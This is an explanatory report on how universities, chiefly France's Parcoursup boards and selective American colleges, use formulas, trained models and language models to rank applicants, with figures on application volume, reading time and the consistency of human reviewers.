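# Algorithmic ranking of university applicants: fairness, volume pressure and human review

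## How do selective universities turn applications into a ranking?

Selective admission is how a university with more applicants than places chooses among them. Staff collect a file on each applicant, compare the files against a set of criteria, and produce an ordered list or a batch of offers. The admissions board is the group of people who formally decide on applicants or rank them. Many boards now use a ranking tool, meaning any software that scores or orders applicants, from a spreadsheet to a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots).

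The number of applications explains much of the interest in such tools. Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, according to its *FAQs* (2025). It had about 7,000 places to fill, according to Gecker's *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (2025). The Common Application, a platform through which students apply to many American colleges at once, counted 9.4 million first-year applications in the 2025–26 season. The House Committee on Education and Workforce cited that figure in a September 2026 letter asking Congress's audit office how widely colleges use AI in admissions.

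Nobody has a good count of how many selective universities use algorithms to rank applicants. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which roughly half of admissions offices already used AI tools by 2023. But the term "AI tools" covers much software that doesn't rank applicants, such as the Georgia Tech software in Gecker's report that spares staff from typing transfer students' courses into a database.

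### One application, three tasks

The stages are easiest to see in France, where applications to thousands of programmes go through one national platform, Parcoursup, on a common calendar. In 2026, about 1,046,000 people confirmed a total of 14 million choices on the platform, not counting apprenticeships, according to Parcoursup's *Retour sur l’examen des vœux par les formations* (2026).

An applicant's file for a selective science programme holds school marks, teachers' appraisals and a statement of motivation. The board that ranks applicants (*commission d'examen des vœux*) does not know where else the applicant has applied. It could open complete files from 7 April 2026 and had to submit its ranking by 20 May, according to *Parcoursup 2026* (2026), a newsletter from DRAIO des Hauts-de-France, a regional guidance office. Offers began on 2 June.

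Turning applications into offers involves three tasks, which public argument about "the algorithm" tends to confuse. Scoring gives each application a number. Deciding determines what rank the board gives the applicant, or whether it refuses them. Matching combines the final rankings from all programmes with the applicants' replies to produce offers. Software can do the scoring, and on Parcoursup it does all of the matching. The dispute is over how much of the deciding it also does.

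French law reserves a minimum share of offers for pupils on scholarships, so the platform moves some of them up the board's ranking before the first offer. Ministère de l’enseignement supérieur's *Document de présentation des algorithmes de Parcoursup* (2021) gives an example with a minimum of 25 percent and three scholarship holders, whom the board has ranked 3rd, 7th and 17th. The program fills the list from the top, taking the next scholarship holder whenever their share would otherwise fall below 25 percent. The three end up 1st, 5th and 9th, and everyone else stays in the same relative order.

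The matching algorithm then allocates places, using a procedure adapted from one that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised. *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique* (Réveillère, 2023) reports how Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist who helped to set up Parcoursup, explained it. Each programme offers its places in the order of its list. Each applicant keeps the best offer received so far and declines the others. Applicants cannot reverse a refusal, but they can give up an offer they have accepted if a programme they prefer makes one later. Programmes offer the freed places to the next applicants on their lists, and this continues until no more places move.

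In the textbook version of the matching process, applicants submit a ranked list of preferences beforehand and a computer runs the whole process at once. Parcoursup runs most of it in real time, and applicants reveal their preferences by responding to offers. Each day, a programme sends out f × C − A new offers, where C is its number of places, f is an overbooking factor that allows for dropouts, and A is the number of its offers currently open or accepted. A programme with 100 places, a factor of 1.1 and 95 offers open or accepted would send out 15 new ones.

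The matching algorithm uses no essays or school reports, so French officials are right to insist that the platform does not examine files. But this defence applies only to the matching algorithm, not to how each board produced the ranking that the algorithm received. Boards often produce that ranking with their own software, known as local algorithms.

American universities have no national matching stage of this kind. Each one makes its own offers and estimates how many applicants will accept. An admissions office may never write out a full ranking, but it still has to choose whom to admit, and a score can influence that choice as much as it influences a French ranking.

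### Marks, files and whole applications

The amount of judgement involved in ranking applicants depends on what the system counts. In a purely exam-based system, examiners use judgement when they set and grade the papers, and applicants are then ranked by their marks alone. China's national entrance examination, the *gaokao*, is the best-known system built around an exam, although its rules also provide for regional quotas and special routes. Candidates sit it in June and then choose universities. Zhang (2026), in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*, reports an estimate by the firm iiMedia Research that 78.4 percent of candidates have used AI to search for universities or draw up an application plan. The software Zhang describes is used by applicants, who have to guess which universities their marks will get them into.

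File-based admission, as practised in France, adds marks from different schools, teachers' comments and a statement of motivation, none of which a common examination has standardised. Someone has to decide how a mark of 15 from one school compares with a 15 from another, and how much weight to give a favourable comment relative to those marks.

In holistic review, readers consider the whole file, including essays, recommendation letters and personal circumstances, without a fixed formula. Lee and colleagues point out that a selective American university is also putting together a class, with several aims that can conflict, so there is no single correct answer to check its decisions against. That makes holistic review hard to automate. It also makes it hard to audit, because a reader who has merely followed a score can nearly always find something in the file that supports the result.

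### Three kinds of ranking tool

The oldest kind is a weighted formula. Each item in the file becomes a number x, staff give each item a weight w, and the score is the sum of the products:

S = Σ w·x

with weights that add up to 1. French schools mark from 0 to 20. Suppose applicant A has 16 in mathematics and 12 in French, while B has 13 and 16. A board that gives mathematics a weight of 0.6 and French 0.4 gets these scores:

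- A: 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 12 = 14.4
- B: 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 16 = 14.2

A is ahead. With equal weights, however, B leads by 14.5 to 14.0. A ranks higher only when the mathematics weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The order can therefore change without any change in the applicants, because it depends on the weights, which the board chooses by human judgement before anyone has read a file.

Real formulas contain many more such choices. MESRI's *L’examen des dossiers dans Parcoursup avec l’outil d’aide à la commission* (2018), a set of training slides from the French higher-education ministry, takes staff through them for a chemistry degree. Teachers' appraisals are in words, so staff assign each possible answer a value between 0 and 20. They choose which subjects count and with what coefficient, and can set these separately for each type of school diploma. They may also add bonus points for everyone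 with a given diploma. Where a mark is missing, the tool drops both the mark and its weight. In the example above, a third applicant with 15 in mathematics and no French mark would therefore score 15.0 and overtake both A and B. The tool flags missing marks, but staff must notice the flag before they can correct the score by hand.

Max Dauchet, a member of Parcoursup's ethics committee, complains in Réveillère's record that "local algorithm" is a poor name for what is just a spreadsheet. Technically he has a point, but the simplicity of the sum doesn't change how much depends on it. A formula also has one advantage over the other kinds of tool, because anyone who has the weights can recompute the score.

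A model can be trained on past decisions instead of using weights chosen by a board. Its developers give it earlier applicants' records and the university's decision on each, and a statistical procedure finds the pattern that best reproduces those decisions. Lee and colleagues describe such a model at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Many applicants had stopped sending standardised test scores, the number of applications had risen, and the admissions office wanted a measure that did not depend on the tests. The model estimated each applicant's probability of admission from academic records and other recorded characteristics. Officers saw the result as a number from 1 to 10 next to the applicant's file.

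A 10 on that scale means that the applicant resembles people the university admitted in the past. The model has no information about whether the university was right to admit them. People also influence the ranking, though less visibly, when they choose which years of data and which features to use. The team built two versions of the model from slightly different historical data. The two were about equally accurate overall, but they put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

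The newest kind of tool is a language model that applies a rubric, a written guide to what earns how many points. It can score prose directly, while the other two kinds need someone to turn the prose into numbers first. Virginia Tech introduced one for the 2025–26 cycle to score applicants' short essays on a 12-point scale. Accounts differ on how it was built. In August 2025 *College Admissions News*, an admissions consultants' newsletter, quoted the university's head of enrolment, Juan Espinoza, on a move from a supervised model, one fitted to past examples, to three language models that vote on the score. In Gecker's report that December, Espinoza describes a model trained on past essays and the scoring rubric. The difference matters because a model fitted to essays that people have already graded picks up those graders' habits, and in that respect belongs with the tools that imitate past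 decisions.

### Where a tool enters

The same score can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where in the process the board uses it.

In France, software usually enters the process by producing a pre-ranking, a first ordering of applicants, before the board deliberates. The ministry offers programmes an optional tool for this. DRAIO des Hauts-de-France describes the tool's output as a possible starting point for the board's work and adds that only the board may decide. The effect of a pre-ranking on an applicant depends on how the board uses it. If members read every file with equal care, it does little more than set the reading order. If they use it to choose which files get a full reading and which get a glance or nothing, the software's ordering determines who gets a person's attention. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, officers could use the score to review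 strong files first, or to flag a file that might otherwise receive limited attention.

A cut-off is a score or rank below which the board refuses applicants or stops considering them. A tool has the most influence when it is used this way, because nobody reads the files that might reveal its mistakes. The American university did not allow this, so no score by itself advanced or eliminated anyone. Selective French programmes may leave an applicant off their list, and the platform then tells the applicant they were refused. For 2026, the authorities are asking these programmes to explain in their public reports which criteria lead them to leave applicants off.

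A tool used as a second reader scores a file that a person also scores, so that the two scores can be compared. Virginia Tech previously had two people score each essay and brought in a third if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and a model score each essay, and a second person is brought in if the scores differ by more than two points. The university says the model only confirms the human score. This fairly describes the model's purpose, but its score also determines which essays a second person reads, whereas previously a second person read all of them.

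A 0-to-20 scale with two decimals has 2,001 possible scores, so a programme with 3,000 applicants will have ties, mostly where scores cluster. If applicants tie for the last place, the tie-breaking rule decides who gets it.

Some software affects the outcome without producing a score. Gecker reports that Stony Brook University in New York is testing AI that summarizes essays and recommendation letters and flags things an admissions officer should consider, such as an illness or a death in the family. An officer who reads the summary instead of the original will miss whatever the software left out.

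### Meaningful human judgement

Nearly every institution that uses these tools says that people make the final decision. This is usually true in the formal sense that a person or committee signs off the result, but a signature alone does not show whether anyone assessed the applicants. In France, the law also requires that people make the decision. *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026), a report by two members of the National Assembly, describes a 2020 Constitutional Council ruling that no decision on an application may rest exclusively on an algorithm and that the board must appraise the applicants' merits.

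A more demanding standard is meaningful human judgement, in which the person considering an applicant has the information, time and authority to reach a different result.

Reviewers need the file and some knowledge of how the score was produced. A reviewer who can see the marks and weights behind scores of 14.4 and 14.2 can tell that A's lead is an artefact of a coefficient, and can look in the rest of the file for a better reason to prefer either applicant. The scores alone give no basis for that judgment. Célia Zolynski, a law professor who spoke for France's human rights commission at the meeting Réveillère records, wants reviewers to be told about a tool's data, weights and reliability. She expects this to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking.

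Reviewers have enough time if they can read what the score leaves out before the ranking is due. The six weeks that French boards had in 2026 could be plenty for two hundred files but far too short for several thousand.

Reviewers have authority if they can rank applicant B above applicant A when the software proposes the opposite, and their decision stands. Zolynski adds that reviewers should face no particular constraint for departing from a tool's output. If they must justify an override in writing but can accept the software's proposal without explanation, they have formal authority, but using it takes extra work.

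A person who lacks any one of the three cannot do the job. A reader who studies both files and leaves A in front has still judged them, so the test does not require disagreement. Setting the coefficients does not meet the test, because it is a judgement about what should count for applicants in general, and a board can debate it without considering any individual applicant.

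## How much time does each application get?

The time available for a file is a matter of division. If R people each have H hours to read N files, the average file gets

m = 60 × R × H ÷ N

minutes of one person's attention. A board that wants two people to read every file separately has to halve the length of each reading. Volume pressure is the shortage of reading time that appears when N is large, R is small and the decision date fixes H. Universities can stretch H a little, as Virginia Tech did when it moved its early deadline from 15 to 1 November for the 2025–26 cycle. Unless they cap applications, though, they mostly have to hire more readers or spend less time on each file.

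### Two French boards

Courbon and Gumbs calculate the reading time for a selective science course at the lycée Montaigne, a secondary school in Bordeaux. The course prepares students for the entrance examinations of elite higher-education schools, and in 2018 it received 2,935 files for 96 places. At ten minutes a file, one person would need 489 hours to read them, more than three months of full-time work. Ten minutes is an assumption, but not an excessive one for a complete file. If six teachers each spent twenty hours reading, they would have about two and a half minutes per file.

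The law degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne is a harder case. Its board had to rank more than 19,000 candidates for 745 places. French law classes the degree as non-selective, so in practice the board cannot refuse anyone and must rank everyone. Spending ten minutes on each application would take about 3,170 hours. In 2025, applications closed on 1 April and the first offers went out on 31 May, which gives a person on a 35-hour week about 305 hours, before subtracting public holidays. The programme would have needed ten or eleven people reading full time, but the board members are lecturers who also have to teach.

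Even that overstates the time available, because boards must finish before offers begin. In 2026 they had only 29 working days to read, or 203 hours per person. Reading the same applications in that time would have taken fifteen or sixteen full-time readers.

Only 2,063 of the Paris 1 candidates ever received an offer. Far enough down the list, the order affects no one, so there is no reason to spend ten minutes deciding who comes 14,000th and who comes 14,001st. This is a fair argument against reading every file with equal care, but the board then needs a way to tell which files are near the cutoff for an offer before anyone has read them. French boards commonly use a pre-ranking for this.

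When a board divides its time unequally, the average doesn't show how much time most applications get. Suppose the Paris 1 board skimmed all 19,000 files for two minutes each, then spent another twenty minutes on each of the 3,800 that looked strongest. The work would take 1,900 hours, an average of six minutes per file, but 15,200 applicants would get only two minutes. Sorting files this way is called triage.

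Nationally, candidates confirmed 14 million choices on Parcoursup in 2026, or about 13 each. Spending ten minutes reviewing each choice would take 2.3 million hours. The true workload is probably somewhat smaller, because the total counts the sub-choices within a grouped application separately.

### Reading in pairs

American colleges have published more about their reading speeds, mainly because some changed their method in the 2010s and had to defend it. The University of Pennsylvania developed what it called committee-based evaluation, in which two admissions officers go through a file together, discuss it and record a recommendation. Previously, one officer read the file alone and wrote a summary for the next. Yvonne Romero da Silva, who oversaw the change at Pennsylvania, later took the method to Rice University in Texas. She said in Rice University's *Rice receives record 20,898 applications*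 (2018) that she knew of more than 30 colleges that were adopting it.

The timings come from Rice; Top Tier Admissions, an admissions consultancy that relays a report in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*; and *How to deal with congestion?* (2018), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog that reproduces part of a *Wall Street Journal* article. The staff minutes below include the time of both members of a pair, and the last row assumes an eight-hour day.

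| Office | Method | Reported pace | Minutes on the clock | Staff minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, before | One officer | 4–5 an hour | 12–15 | 12–15 | Top Tier Admissions |
| Penn, after | Pair | 15 an hour | 4 | 8 | Top Tier Admissions |
| Rice | Pair | 6–10 an hour | 6–10 | 12–20 | Rice University |
| Georgia Tech, Rice, Bucknell | Pair | Can be under 8 minutes | Under 8 | Under 16 | *How to deal with congestion?* |
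| Many other offices | One officer | 25–30 a day | 16–19 | 16–19 | Rice University |

Eight minutes of paired reading is less hasty than it sounds, because two people work on the file for those eight minutes and part of the time they save is writing time. Under the old system at Swarthmore, a small college in Pennsylvania, a first reader rated each file and wrote a summary, and a second reader then did the same. Swarthmore Phoenix's *Admissions office changes method of reviewing applications* (2016) describes days of solitary reading that could run until eleven at night. After the change, the college dropped the summaries, stopped using part-time readers, and expected to send decisions on more than 7,700 applications on time.

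But paired reading has drawbacks. In the version the *Wall Street Journal* described, one officer reads the transcript, test scores and counsellor's recommendation while the other reads the essays and activities. Neither reads the whole file, which is odd for holistic review, and in many cases nobody looks at the application again. Because the two officers talk as they read, their opinions aren't independent, so the office can't learn from differences between separate scores. Staff at both Rice and Swarthmore argue that having to defend a view aloud exposes a reader's biases. That is plausible, but neither college reports having tested it by reading the same files both in pairs and separately.

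Rice is the most useful comparison for the French cases, because its 20,898 applications are close to the number that the Paris 1 law board had to rank. At the pace Rice reports, twenty staff working in ten pairs would read them in 209 to 348 hours, or five to nine working weeks. Staff can therefore read that many applications, but not if they are a group of lecturers who have to fit the work around their teaching.

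Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications, 10.2 percent more than the year before and the fifth record in a row. At 12 to 20 staff minutes each, they would take between 11,500 and 19,200 hours, or 14 to 24 weeks for twenty people.

### Where the applications come from

The Common Application received 10,786,782 first-year applications in the 2025–2026 season, up 6 percent from the previous season (Hughes, Correa and colleagues, 2026, *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*). The House committee's figure of 9.4 million is probably lower because it comes from the platform's in-season updates, which leave out colleges that joined recently.

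Since 2016–17 the number of applications has grown by 154 percent, because there are 70 percent more applicants and each sends, on average, 49 percent more applications. But the platform also grew from 701 member institutions to 1,146, and some applicants to the new members would otherwise have applied by another route. The number of applications per member is a better measure of the load on an admissions office. It rose 55 percent over the same period, from about 6,100 to about 9,400, but by less than 2 percent in the latest year.

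Applicants send more applications partly because an extra one costs little and the outcome of each is uncertain. Suppose an applicant has a 20 percent chance at each of five colleges, and the decisions are independent. The chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, and applying to ten colleges raises it to 89 percent. Now suppose every applicant applies to ten and the colleges make no more offers than before. The chance at each college falls to 10 percent, and the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. That is about the same as when everyone applied to five, but the colleges have twice as many files to read. Real decisions aren't independent, since colleges see much the same record, but the incentive to apply to more colleges remains. Britain's national application service, UCAS, limits this growth by allowing at most five choices.

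The pattern of applications fits this account. Common App found that member colleges whose applicants had applied to an average of at least 12 members admitted 24 percent of applicants on average. All of these colleges were private. Where applicants had applied to an average of fewer than eight members, the admission rate was 75 percent. According to Higher Ed Dive, the analysis attributes this pattern to applicants spreading their risk. Low admission rates may lead students to apply to more colleges, but the extra applications may also lower admission rates, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

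A common form makes each extra application even less work, and changes to a form can have large effects on the number of applications. Applications to Swarthmore rose by 41 percent in one year, which the college newspaper attributes to several changes in the college's application. This before-and-after comparison covers only one college and has no control group, though a rise of that size is hard to explain by chance.

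The evidence that test-optional rules increased applications is mostly timing. The share of Common Application members requiring a standardised test score fell from about 55 percent in 2019–20 to 4 percent in 2023–24, and Hughes and colleagues note that applications climbed more steeply over the same period. Students with poor scores had a new reason to try selective colleges. But the pandemic began around the same time, and several public universities in Texas joined the platform after 2019–20. In the latest season, the number of applicants reporting a score rose by 11 percent and the number not reporting one fell by 5 percent. Total applications still went up, and test-optional rules are a poor explanation for that part of the rise.

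AI help with writing is the newest proposed explanation for the rise in applications, and the one with the least evidence. A chatbot that can adapt an essay for a tenth college makes the tenth application less work. But applications had been climbing for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the platform's totals don't separate applicants who used a chatbot from those who didn't.

Volume pressure is a problem for sought-after programmes. Many other colleges want more applicants, and a college that admits nearly everyone has little use for a fine-grained ranking. American four-year not-for-profit colleges accepted 73 percent of first-year applications in autumn 2022, and only 30 percent of the students they admitted enrolled, according to *Research and Reports* from NACAC, the national association of admissions counsellors. In 2025–26, 41.3 percent of Common Application members received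 fewer applications than the year before, and 26.2 percent saw a fall of at least 5 percent, according to The College Investor. The number of people opening an account on the platform also fell slightly, for the first time in the decade. *With students scarce, college admissions offices get friendlier, less intimidating* (Marcus, 2026) reports on colleges trying to make the process easier to attract applicants.

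### How consistent are human readers?

People who object to ranking software usually picture a careful human reader as the alternative. Several studies have looked at what human reviewers do in practice.

*Clouds Make Nerds Look Good* (Simonsohn) uses data on 682 undergraduate applications to one American university. Two reviewers each recommended for or against admission, and they disagreed on 119 files, or 17 percent. The second reviewer could see the first one's recommendation, so independent reviews would probably have produced more disagreement.

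Simonsohn mainly studied how weather affected reviewers' decisions. The two reviewers normally read a given file on different days, so he could compare their verdicts on the same applicant under different cloud cover. On cloudier days reviewers gave more weight to academic ratings and less to social ones such as leadership, but they were no harsher overall. Going from a clear sky to complete overcast changed an applicant's predicted chance of a favourable recommendation by 11.9 percentage points on average, and a more ordinary change of one standard deviation in cloud cover changed it by 2.7 points. The result held after controlling for rain, wind, temperature and the usual cloudiness of the date.

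Simonsohn's proposed explanation, that clouds bring academic pursuits to mind, deserves some doubt because it draws on priming experiments, and several well-known priming findings later failed to replicate. The paper cites one of these, that reading words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. The 17 percent disagreement doesn't depend on any theory about clouds, and it is the better guide to how much to trust one reader's verdict.

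The order in which reviewers meet applicants also matters. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, analysed 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers for an American business school. Interviewers saw four or five applicants a day and scored each from 1 to 5. When the average score earlier in the day was one standard deviation higher, the next applicant scored about 0.075 points lower. This is small against a typical spread of 0.9 points, but an applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the business-school admission test, to make up for it. The effect grew as the day went on. It did not appear clearly in the separate marks for qualities such as communication, so the researchers thought interviewers were rationing high overall scores within each day rather than misjudging an applicant by contrast with the last one.

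Gino supplied the data for this study and has since been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which Gino denies. In September 2023, Simonsohn wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record the sources of their data, that a partial check of the files had found no sign of tampering. The university's admissions office no longer had access to the original records. Until someone repeats the analysis on other data, the exact effect size should carry limited weight.

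Other research finds that reading order can affect scores in different ways. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes contrast, where a weak essay makes the next one look better, from assimilation, where it pulls the next score down, and presents evidence of assimilation. The review of earlier work in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) finds that judges most commonly place later items higher. A board therefore can't correct for order with a single adjustment. If it reads files in random order, the errors at least fall on applicants at random. Reading them in order of a software score removes that protection, because high-scoring files are then read together and any assimilation would reinforce the score.

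Admissions staff complain most often about fatigue, and the evidence for it in admissions is mainly their own testimony. Romero da Silva wondered whether the 30th application of the day gets the same consideration as the first five or ten. Reviewers interviewed for *BiasEye* (2024), a study that designed a screening tool, said they defaulted to middling scores as they tired. They also said an applicant's marks influenced how they judged the rest of the file, so even readers with no ranking tool may end up relying on marks. The effect of fatigue is hard to measure. A famous study of Israeli parole judges attributed harsher rulings to fatigue, but critics replied that the judges might have ordered cases by difficulty, and that the longer time needed to grant parole could inflate the effect. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* avoids the ordering problem by using bank loan decisions that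 a computer system assigned to staff. The sources for this report include no comparable study of admissions files.

A second weather study, by Donald Redelmeier and Simon Baxter and quoted by Blattman, looked at interviews. Among 2,926 candidates for the University of Toronto's medical school between 2004 and 2009, those interviewed on rainy days scored about 1 percent lower, equivalent to a 10 percent lower mark on the medical admission test. Rain might have affected the candidates as well as the interviewers, which isn't a concern with written files. A 1 percent shift makes no difference to most candidates, but it could decide the outcome for the roughly 100 a year who scored within 1 percent of the admission threshold, according to Wake Forest University's *Scheduling a College Admissions Interview?*.

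Simonsohn treats the cloud result as a reason to combine an applicant's ratings with a simple formula, since a formula applies the same weights in any weather. His argument about consistency is sound, although a formula with a badly chosen weight will repeat the same mistake for every applicant it affects. A formula helps less with volume than it seems to, because the ratings in his data were scores from 1 to 4 that the first reviewer gave after reading the application. Weighing those ratings was the quick step, and a person would still have had to read each file.

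## How do French admissions boards use ranking tools?

French boards that receive thousands of files also start with a formula. It mainly uses school marks, which the platform already holds, so unlike Simonsohn's, it doesn't need readers to rate applicants first. A spreadsheet can rank every applicant before anyone opens a file. The dispute in France is about how boards use that ranking.

### From APB to Parcoursup

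Until 2017, applicants used an earlier national system, Admission post-bac (APB). Selective programmes ranked files under APB much as they do now, but non-selective university degrees did not look at files. When one of these degrees had too many applicants, APB sorted them by where they lived and how high they had placed the degree among their choices, and drew lots as a last resort. *Un premier bilan de l'accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2020), a report by France's national auditors, the Cour des comptes, puts the median weight of geography in admission to first-year medicine in 2017 at 72 percent, against 14 percent for school results. The estimate leaves out the order of applicants' choices, which probably mattered too.

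The lottery angered families. On 30 August 2017 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, also gave the ministry formal notice that APB did not comply with data protection law. It ordered the ministry to stop deciding by algorithm alone, as APB had done for oversubscribed degrees, where no one had considered the applicant.

The law of 8 March 2018 created Parcoursup and gave every programme, including non-selective degrees, an admissions board. The ministry had to find places for about 700,000 school leavers under the new rules by that September. Courbon and Gumbs point out that most of the people running non-selective degrees had never ranked applicants. The ministry offered them a spreadsheet that selective programmes had already used under the previous system, APB.

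The reform therefore put people in charge of ranking and made school results decisive in degrees where they had hardly counted before. In first-year medicine, the median weight of school results rose to about 90 percent in 2018 and 2019, and the median weight of geography fell to zero.

A board consists of some or all of the programme's teachers. It sets its own criteria within the institution's general framework and can use whatever tools it likes. However, the Cour des comptes found administrative staff on some boards, and where university departments had refused to form a board, people from outside the discipline sometimes did the work.

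### The ministry's spreadsheet, step by step

In 2019, a third of programmes, covering two-thirds of applicants, used the ministry's optional tool. Other programmes built their own tools, and some with few applications ranked them by hand.

The process begins when the platform sends the board each applicant's marks and reports from the last two years of school, the results of the early *baccalauréat* papers, and a form with the teachers' and head's opinions of the applicant. For most programmes it withholds the name, home address and age. Schools enter the academic record for applicants still in French secondary education, roughly two-thirds of the total. The others, who include students changing course and adults returning to study, enter their own. Roussel, Blaise and colleagues (2026) count 381,000 applicants in 2025 who were not school leavers in *8e rapport annuel au Parlement*, the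 latest report of the ethics committee that oversees Parcoursup. They note that the marks and the spreadsheet were designed for school leavers, and that boards still have no settled way to compare the two groups.

Next the board sets the coefficients. One law degree in Paris favoured the *baccalauréat* mark in French, while another favoured history and geography. Boards also tend to include mathematics, even for programmes whose published expectations don't mention it.

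A coefficient shows what a board wanted to reward, which can differ from what the formula rewards in practice. The Cour des comptes gives the example of a law degree with a high coefficient for economics. That coefficient has almost no effect on the ranking if few applicants took economics, or if nearly all who did got the same mark.

A board can add qualitative scores. Scoring teachers' appraisals takes little work, because staff set the value of each possible answer only once. Scoring statements of motivation, which could run to 1,500 characters, takes more work because someone has to read each one and type in a score. At two minutes each, 3,000 statements would take 100 hours.

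Whether anyone reads the statements can decide who gets a place. In the earlier example, applicant A's marks averaged 14.4 and B's 14.2. If marks count for 85 percent of the score and motivation for 15 percent, each out of 20, A's lead from marks is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 points. B overtakes A if B's motivation score is more than about 1.13 points higher (0.17 ÷ 0.15). But if nobody reads the statements and every applicant receives a 10, A stays ahead, and motivation has no effect on the ranking despite its 15 percent weight.

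A board can also add bonus points, not only for particular diplomas but also for pupils who took part in the *cordées de la réussite*, a scheme in which universities support pupils at partner schools. In 2025, nearly 40 percent of non-apprenticeship programmes said they would take the scheme into account. The spreadsheet adds the bonus for the whole group, so no one has to read individual applications to award it.

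The board must also break ties. Even if scores on the Paris 1 law list were spread evenly, more than nine applicants would share each possible score. A board can read the tied files and judge the applicants, or it can separate them without judging them by adding another numerical criterion, such as the mark in one subject.

The result is the pre-ranking, which the board is then supposed to deliberate on. Members can move applicants up or down, and in selective programmes they also decide whom to refuse. Non-selective degrees can instead make an offer conditional on remedial classes, known as *oui, si* ("yes, if"). The Cour des comptes found that a growing number of programmes also use the spreadsheet to propose those conditions. The institution then submits the finished list to the platform.

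Tools that programmes build themselves can differ greatly from this model. The ministry's spreadsheet gives a mark of 14 the same value wherever the pupil earned it. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective school of political science, instead scores the gap between a pupil's mark and the class average. A pupil with 14 in a class that averages 11 scores +3, and one with 16 in a class that averages 15 scores +1, so the pupil with the lower mark gets the higher score. Vincent Tiberj, the sociologist behind the tool, told Courbon and Gumbs that the share of scholarship holders rose from 6.5 percent in 2017 to between 10 and 11.5 percent from 2019. The tool also favours scholarship holders directly, and national quotas for them began in 2018, so these figures don't show how much of the rise is due to the new scale.

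Sports science deans designed a shared ranking tool in 2018 and put it online, with the points for each subject and each type of *baccalauréat*. No other discipline has been as open about its formula. According to the Cour des comptes, almost every sports science department uses the tool, and each board has discretion only over remedial classes.

### How the platform reorders the list

The platform changes the submitted list before it makes any offers, partly to apply the scholarship minimum described earlier. It also limits the share of applicants from outside the local education district, or *académie*, in non-selective degrees with more applicants than places. The rector, who heads the district, sets this cap each year. In 2019 the caps ranged from 5 to 50 percent.

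A low cap can push outsiders far down the list. If the cap is 5 percent and the program fills the list from the top, as it does for scholarship holders, it can't place an outsider above 20th, because 19 locals out of 20 is exactly 95 percent. An outsider whom the board ranked first would drop to 20th, and the next outsider could come no higher than 40th. In 2018 some rectors set the cap at 1 percent, which would have moved an outsider ranked first to 100th. The following year the ministry told them to go no lower than 5 percent. It also began to treat the three districts of the Paris region as one.

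Other rules apply to particular kinds of course. A computer program allocates boarding places in preparatory classes, the two-year courses that lead to the *grandes écoles*. Short technical courses reserve places for pupils with vocational or technological diplomas. Roussel and colleagues explain that a course with 30 places, half of them reserved, works like two separate courses of 15.

The Cour des comptes found that, for the non-selective degrees in highest demand, the platform's quotas raised the weight of geographical criteria in the ranking by 16 percentage points and that of social criteria by one point. An applicant's final position on one of these lists is therefore a poor guide to the board's own assessment. Courbon and Gumbs, in the summary of their report, describe the platform's changes to boards' lists as marginal. That may be fair across all programmes, since many have places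 for everyone who wants one, but it isn't true of these degrees.

Small differences in one board's list, such as those a coefficient can produce, can also affect people who never applied to its programme. If a popular programme moves an applicant up and makes an offer, the applicant gives up a place somewhere else, which goes to the next person on that list, and so on. *Parcoursup à la croisée des chemins* (Falque-Pierrotin, Berry and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report of the ethics committee, compares this to a line of dominoes. The effects run only from the programmes that applicants prefer to those they like less. The committee regards this as a property of the matching algorithm, not a defect.

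### What the auditors found

The Cour des comptes conducted about 60 interviews, visited nine universities and 17 schools, and obtained the platform's data for 2017 to 2019. The auditors concluded that the boards' work was increasingly automated. In their view, programmes with thousands of applications had no alternative in the few weeks or days available, and people intervened only marginally. Board members deliberated when they set the weights, but after that they might discuss no files at all, or only awkward ones such as those with missing marks.

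There is stronger evidence that automation was widespread by 2019 than that individual boards had come to rely on it more. The number of applicants who received automatic bonuses rose from 148,477 in 2017 to 462,015 in 2019. But 2017 was the last year of APB, when non-selective degrees did not rank applicants on their files, so much of the increase could reflect the introduction of ranking in those degrees. The auditors also found that boards hardly changed their settings between 2018 and 2019.

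The auditors also used machine learning to find out what the rankings rewarded in practice. They described each applicant with 56 variables, covering school results, motivation, type of diploma and previous studies, social background, geography and identity. For each programme, they then trained a model to find which variables best predicted an applicant's rank. The more a variable helped the prediction, the higher its estimated weight. The auditors say this allowed them to decipher some 15,000 local algorithms without having the formulas.

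The auditors call the lists they analysed *pré-classements*, meaning the boards' own rankings before quotas were applied, not the software's first ordering. The estimates therefore include any changes a board made in deliberation. They published detailed results for four programmes in very high demand: two law degrees in Paris and two preparatory classes in mathematics, physics and engineering.

| Estimated weight in the 2019 ranking (%) | Law 1 | Law 2 | Preparatory class 1 | Preparatory class 2 |
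|---|---|---|---|---|
| School results and teachers' opinions | 90 | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Statement of motivation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Type of diploma and previous studies | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Social, geographical and identity criteria | 4 | 12 | 22 | 9 |
| Share of all criteria that are easy to automate | 97 | 88 | 81 | 60 |
| Precision of the model | 82 | 90 | 45 | 51 |

The main identity criterion was the school the applicant attended. Sex, nationality and the origin of the first name had a negligible effect in all four programmes.

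The auditors concluded that the first law degree almost certainly produced its ranking automatically, but said they could not be sure. Their caution was justified because, although the criteria were easy to automate, a lecturer who read all the files and cared only about marks would produce the same pattern as a spreadsheet.

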